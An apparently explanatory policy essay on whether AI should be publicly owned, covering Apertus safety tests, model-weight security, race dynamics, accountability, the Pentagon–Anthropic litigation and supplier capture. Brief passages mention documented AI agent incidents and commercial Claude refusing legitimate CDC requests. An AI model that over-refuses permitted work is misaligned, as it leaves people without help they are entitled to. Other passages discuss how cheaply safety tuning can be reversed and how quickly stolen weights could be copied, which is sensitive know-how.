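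The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had described incidents similar to OpenAI's and that METR had documented dozens across all the major AI companies. We know about these incidents because somebody kept records of what the agents did. If a private user's copy of Kimi K2 did the same thing, there might be no record and nobody to report it, so these numbers don't show that open-weight models are safer.

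### How carefully did Switzerland test Apertus?

The Swiss team tested both versions of Apertus for safety. Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured how the first version handled harmful material in 12 languages, including Arabic, Bengali and Hungarian. This matters for a multilingual model because safeguards are often weaker in languages with less training data. On crime, the small model's scores differed by less than six points between its best and worst languages, so the protection was at least fairly even.

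*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes tests of the newer version that covered harmful requests, toxic language, social bias and invented facts. The tests also checked whether the model refuses harmless questions, since a model can score well on safety by refusing nearly everything. The team ran a three-stage safety review that included a manual evaluation the model had to pass, and gave outside parties early access.

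Training the model on preferred answers raised the average safety score of the small version by 3.9 points and the large version by 5.4. The team then gave the small version a final round of training on its charter of principles, using 8,354 prompts, which took two hours on 128 GPUs. At the Isambard-AI rate, those 256 GPU-hours would cost about £240. Adjusting a model's behaviour can therefore be very cheap, both for a public developer and for anyone who wants to reverse the developer's changes.

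The team released the large version without that final round because the round seemed to make the model worse at mathematics. After the release, they found that a mismatch in settings had caused the problem. With the settings corrected, the round improved agreement with the charter by only 2.4 percent, so users probably lost little. But even in a university project with no shareholders, the team chose to release the larger model on time and look for the cause later.

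These checks look reasonable for a model of Apertus's ability. Tse and colleagues recommend only light measures for open models this far below the frontier. Apertus's safety record is therefore weak evidence of whether a public body could handle a dangerous model.

Developers of a public frontier model would also have to choose between full openness and preventing harm, a choice that Apertus's developers avoided. Officials of the Asian Development Bank warn in their foreword to the study by Stinckwich and colleagues that requiring full openness could conflict with the "do no harm" principle for digital public goods. A public laboratory whose model was good at hacking hospital computer systems would have to withhold the weights and protect them from theft.

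### Could a public laboratory keep its weights secret?

A thief who steals a closed model gets everything that a user of an open one has, plus a stronger model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025. This is mildly reassuring, although a thief could keep a theft secret. The report also warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. These are usually states, which Lohn describes as having large teams and some of the world's most advanced and secretive tools.

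Public research computers have a worse record. In May 2020, attackers broke into academic supercomputers in several European countries. The University of Edinburgh shut users out of ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer, for more than a week. Several German centres and the Swiss centre that later trained Apertus also closed access. Some intruders used the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

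Many centres have strengthened their login checks since then, but part of the problem is that they exist to serve many researchers. Each of Isambard-AI's many projects brings its own people and programs. A company can limit access to its most valuable weights to a few employees, but an academic machine restricted that way would be of little use to academics.

Research centres also have fast internet connections, because scientists need to move large files. A thief could copy a compressed version of Kimi K2 (500 gigabytes) over an ordinary research connection of 10 gigabits a second in under seven minutes, so the centre might not discover the theft until it was complete.

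So a public frontier model would need its own secure site, more like a weapons laboratory than Isambard-AI. Sitaraman and Pascal propose something like this. Governments have one advantage in that they hold classified information about foreign hackers that AI companies cannot normally see.

Their record with digital secrets is mixed, however. In 2017, malicious software disrupted about a third of the NHS trusts in England. It spread using a hacking tool that the NSA had built and somebody had stolen and published. The NSA lost the tool despite having some of the best security experts in the world. A public model that could find software flaws as well as Mythos does would be at least as attractive to steal.

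The same secrecy would make a public laboratory's model harder to use. The more hospitals and universities the laboratory served directly, the more carefully it would have to keep them away from the weights. It could do this as companies already do, by letting users send requests to the model without giving them access to the machines that hold it.

### Would public ownership end the race?

A company that delays a model to test it can lose customers to a rival that does not. A public laboratory has no sales or share price to protect, so in theory it could delay a model for testing more easily.

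A public option would not necessarily slow private AI companies. It leaves them in business, and the competitive pressure it is meant to create may make them rush more. Public ownership could end the race between American companies only if the government took over all the leading ones, which is more than even Schneier and Sanders propose.

Public ownership of AI would still leave the race between countries. Hedlin's case for American open models rests partly on rivalry with China, which he presents as a reason for more public effort. The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent. The Manhattan Project was publicly owned, but it began as a race against Germany, and Soviet spies stole its designs. The United States and the Soviet Union then built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons in government programmes, without pressure from shareholders.

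A public laboratory might still use a lead more cautiously than a company would. If its nearest rival were six months behind, it could spend three months on extra tests and stay ahead. A company could do the same, but its investors might object. The public laboratory would need its government to support the delay, and a government that saw AI as a contest with China might want to speed up instead. An international laboratory could remove the rivalry among its member countries, but not their rivalry with other countries.

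Governments can also slow a company down without owning it, as the US government did with Fable 5. The US could require longer testing of every American model, so that a careful company would not fall behind its domestic competitors. This would do more to slow the race between American companies than a single public laboratory could, and it would cost much less.

### Is accountable AI safer?

The other main argument for public ownership is that officials have to answer to the public. In the Medicare case, for example, an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a senator asked for them. The documents revealed the government's own delays as well as OpenAI's. Forcing OpenAI to release its internal emails would take a court case or a specific law.

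But Services Australia was accountable to the public all along, and its portal was still insecure. Afterwards, accountability helped identify who had been slow. It can prevent the next incident only if officials expect to suffer for a failure and have the money and skills to avoid one. American agencies are public too, yet they did not complete the required risk paperwork for most of their high-impact uses of AI.

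Accountability also gets weaker as a model becomes more dangerous. Parliament can question the people who run a translation service, and journalists can try the service. A secret laboratory with a model that finds flaws in hospital software would have to hide much of its work from both. This secrecy would protect the weights, but it would also remove some of the scrutiny that was supposed to make the laboratory safer than a company.

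Inspectors with security clearance could partly solve this, as they do for other secret government work. METR has called for independent investigations of serious incidents at AI companies, and a public laboratory could agree to such investigations in advance. The inspectors would need the right to enter uninvited and should not report to the ministry that runs the laboratory.

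## Could public AI be captured by governments or suppliers?

A public AI service depends on the government that funds it and on the companies that sell it chips, cloud space or models. The current government could use the service against its opponents. A supplier could use the service to win customers who later find it too expensive to switch suppliers.

### What could a government do with a national chatbot?

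A government that runs a free chatbot to help people with taxes, benefits and letters to officials could train it to praise government policy or avoid awkward subjects. China requires chatbots offered to the public, including those from private companies, to uphold "core socialist values". Democratic governments can also influence models they don't own. In July 2025, President Trump ordered American agencies to buy only "ideologically neutral" models, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude. Owning a model makes it easier to slant, because officials don't need a company's agreement and might not have to publish a rule.

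The chatbot would also collect its users' questions, which can reveal debts, illnesses or an uncertain immigration status. Companies hold such questions too, but the state usually has to make a legal demand for them, which the company can fight in court. If a ministry runs the service, another ministry might get the same records just by emailing a request.

Officials could also refuse service to a newspaper or campaign group that criticises them, or delay its application for computing time. This would do less damage if the critic could still use a commercial chatbot or download Apertus, so a public option is safer than a public monopoly.

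Most public AI services are too new to offer much evidence about capture by governments or suppliers. The best evidence so far comes from a dispute over a private model.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the military to use Claude for work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Only the contract imposed these two limits. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) notes that Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means to enforce the limits.

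In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

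Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. Eight civilian agencies ordered an end to their use of Claude, most within hours. No other American company had received the designation before, according to the entry for *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* in Clearinghouse's database of court cases.

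### Where the litigation stands

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results.

In California, Judge Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond first. Part of her evidence was the timing. Officials wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation after announcing it. The day after the designation became final, the memo's author emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin cancelled the ban on contractors' business with Anthropic, the civilian agencies' orders and the designation under the first law. The government's appeal was still pending in October.

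A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September and upheld the Pentagon's designation, ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The second law, from 2018, defines supply-chain risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The two judges reasoned that Anthropic could limit what the Pentagon can do with Claude because it trains every new version of the model. They also thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions about AI regulation.

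Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to stop sabotage and deception, and that a supplier openly stating its terms was engaging in neither. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and being called a threat.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can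 keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors build for it, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude in their other work.

### Would a public laboratory have refused?

If the Pentagon had owned the laboratory that made Claude, no outside company could have refused its requests. Staff could still have objected or resigned. Officials can refuse an illegal order, but the Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses. A private supplier therefore provided a check that a state-run service might lack.

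Anthropic's refusal was a weak check, though. Hegseth told the company that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, so the military could probably turn to another supplier's model for the same purpose. It is also fair to ask why unelected executives should decide which lawful uses of AI to allow the military. Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. A law against mass surveillance with AI would bind every supplier and every public laboratory. Parliament or Congress could also write such limits into the law that creates a public laboratory, and a minister would then need a vote to remove them.

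The dispute also shows how heavily a state can punish a refusal. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, and it waited 27 days for the first court order in its favour. It could afford to fight in two courts at once, but a small non-profit like Metagov, which hosts public models, probably could not. A public laboratory would be even weaker, because a minister could replace its director or cut its budget without taking any action that a court could review.

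A shared public gateway can make such a punishment spread faster, because a central office that adds a model for many agencies can also quickly remove it from all of them. The General Services Administration, which runs USAi, was among the eight that cut off Anthropic.

### How suppliers gain a hold

A public body that needs new versions of a model depends on whoever trains them. It can keep an old version, but the judges in the majority wrote that the military cannot use systems "trapped in amber". Even people who think the Pentagon abused its power can accept that point.

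A supplier can hinder a public agency without meaning to. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had written its rules for the general public, and they limited the work of disease experts by causing Claude to refuse some of the agency's requests. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

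Free offers can create a more lasting dependence. Suppose a cloud company donates credits to a public research programme. A laboratory uses them to store its data on the company's servers, writes its code with the company's tools and teaches its students to use those tools. When the credits run out, the laboratory can either pay the company or spend months moving its data and code elsewhere. Governments get similar offers. In August 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 each for a year, and by September 2026 its government deal had switched to charging for use.

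The supplier's power depends on how much it costs to leave:

**Largest yearly overcharge a customer will tolerate = cost of moving ÷ years of planned use**

Suppose switching suppliers would cost a laboratory $60,000 and it expects to need the service for three more years (the figures are invented). Its current supplier can charge up to $20,000 a year more than a rival before the laboratory would save money by leaving. If the laboratory had written its code to run on either service, so that switching cost only $6,000, the limit would fall to $2,000 a year.

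Chips can also make it hard for customers to switch suppliers. Much AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's own system for programming its chips, and often needs changes to run on another company's chips. Davies and Vipra found that many governments also rely on hardware companies to train people to use the machines, which gives those companies another way to keep customers.

The larger concern in the report for the Ada Lovelace Institute is that public compute could entrench the companies that already dominate AI, because the state pays them for their products. Some interviewees added that a government weakens its bargaining position by asking specifically for AI hardware, because fewer companies can bid. Large companies may also train models on public machines and keep all the profit. Programmes often require researchers to publish their results, but rarely ask for a share of later profits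 or restrict commercial use.

Davies and Vipra put federal funding for NAIRR, the American research pilot, at $30 million and private contributions at $80 million, so companies supplied nearly three-quarters of the total. The Genesis Mission also relies on company contributions, on a far larger scale. If a big donor left either programme, researchers could lose their computing time halfway through a project.

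These figures show that suppliers could make researchers dependent on them, but not how often this happens. NAIRR could find out by asking researchers, a year after their credits end, whether they now pay the company that donated the credits.

### The case for partnership

Partnering with companies is often the quickest way to start. NAIRR could start without its full budget because companies already had machines running. Traditional public supercomputers often took more than five years to buy, according to Davies and Vipra, though Isambard-AI shows that a government can move much faster.

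Sharing the cost with a company also protects a programme from a sudden change of government priorities. Britain paused a planned national supercomputer that would have cost about £900 million over five or six years. A government that rents has less spending to cancel, and the company has already paid for the building.

Renting also makes it easier to keep up with new hardware. Britain's ARCHER2, a supercomputer in Edinburgh, has only general-purpose processors, which suit scientific simulations but not AI. Some experts now think that was the wrong choice. Under a voucher scheme like India's, researchers choose the chips they need, and the cloud company bears much of the risk that those chips become outdated.

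A partnership is reasonable if the public programme could afford to leave within a few months. A promise of free computing is not a good reason to accept terms that make leaving harder.

### Seven protections

Each of these protections works against some kinds of capture and does little about others.

| Protection | What it helps prevent | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Arm's-length board | Ministers or suppliers quietly choosing who gets access | Ministers appointing allies to the board |
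| Multi-year funding | Threats to cut next year's budget | A legislature taking the money back |
| Published model rules | Secret changes to what a model may say | Rules that are public but unfair |
| Query privacy | Officials or companies building files on users | Misuse that nobody can see |
| Portable workloads | Overcharging customers who cannot move | A shortage of other places to go |
| Several providers | One company's failure, refusal or price rise | A government order to all of them |
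| Independent audit | Bias and favouritism going unnoticed | Harm that happens before the audit |

Britain's AI Research Resource has some of these protections. Its published criteria, peer review and partial lottery make it hard for an official to favour a friend or exclude a critic unnoticed, and its mix of chips gives it some choice of supplier. But the government shares the final decision on large awards and can pause projects. It also chose the consultants who evaluated the programme. An audit for capture would have to examine which applicants the programme rejected and why.

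The European supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, divides control between governments. The EU provides half the money and its member states provide the other half. Half of the computing time is for researchers from across the EU, and member states decide how to use the rest. A scientist in conflict with their own government could therefore still apply for time from the EU-wide half.

Davies and Vipra recommend that boards include members from universities, civil society and smaller companies as well as large ones, and that officials be required to wait before taking jobs in the industry they dealt with. To make a programme less dependent on one supplier, they suggest buying equipment that follows common standards and reserving some capacity to test smaller firms' hardware. They warn that combining too many different systems would make a facility harder to use.

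Multi-year funding protects a public institution less than it seems to, as US public broadcasting shows. Congress used to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years in advance, partly to protect it from political pressure. In July 2025, Congress took back $1.1 billion that it had already approved, and the corporation closed. Advance funding still had some benefit, because politicians had to vote publicly to withdraw the money, whereas they could have threatened the next year's budget in private.

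Published rules help only if someone checks that the model follows them. The Apertus charter is public, but principles such as preventing harm are too general to reveal a political slant. An auditor could write 200 requests to criticise the governing party and 200 matching requests about the opposition. If the model refused 60 of the first set and 20 of the second, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Repeating the test on every new version would show when the slant appeared.

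Query privacy is the hardest protection to design, because the same records can identify both dissidents and criminals. A chatbot that answers questions about benefits can do little harm, so it should delete conversations quickly, but a model that can find software flaws needs some monitoring. One possible compromise comes from the Pentagon's version of Claude, which gave each request a risk score that Anthropic could not see. In a public service, an independent inspector could hold the scores and read a conversation only when its score was very high.

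Protecting a service from ministers also makes it less accountable to voters, who cannot vote out an independent board. One solution is for the legislature to set the limits in law, let the board run the service within them, and give anyone the board turns away a right to appeal to a court. A newspaper that lost access to a national chatbot could then go to a judge with the power to overrule the government, as Anthropic could in March.
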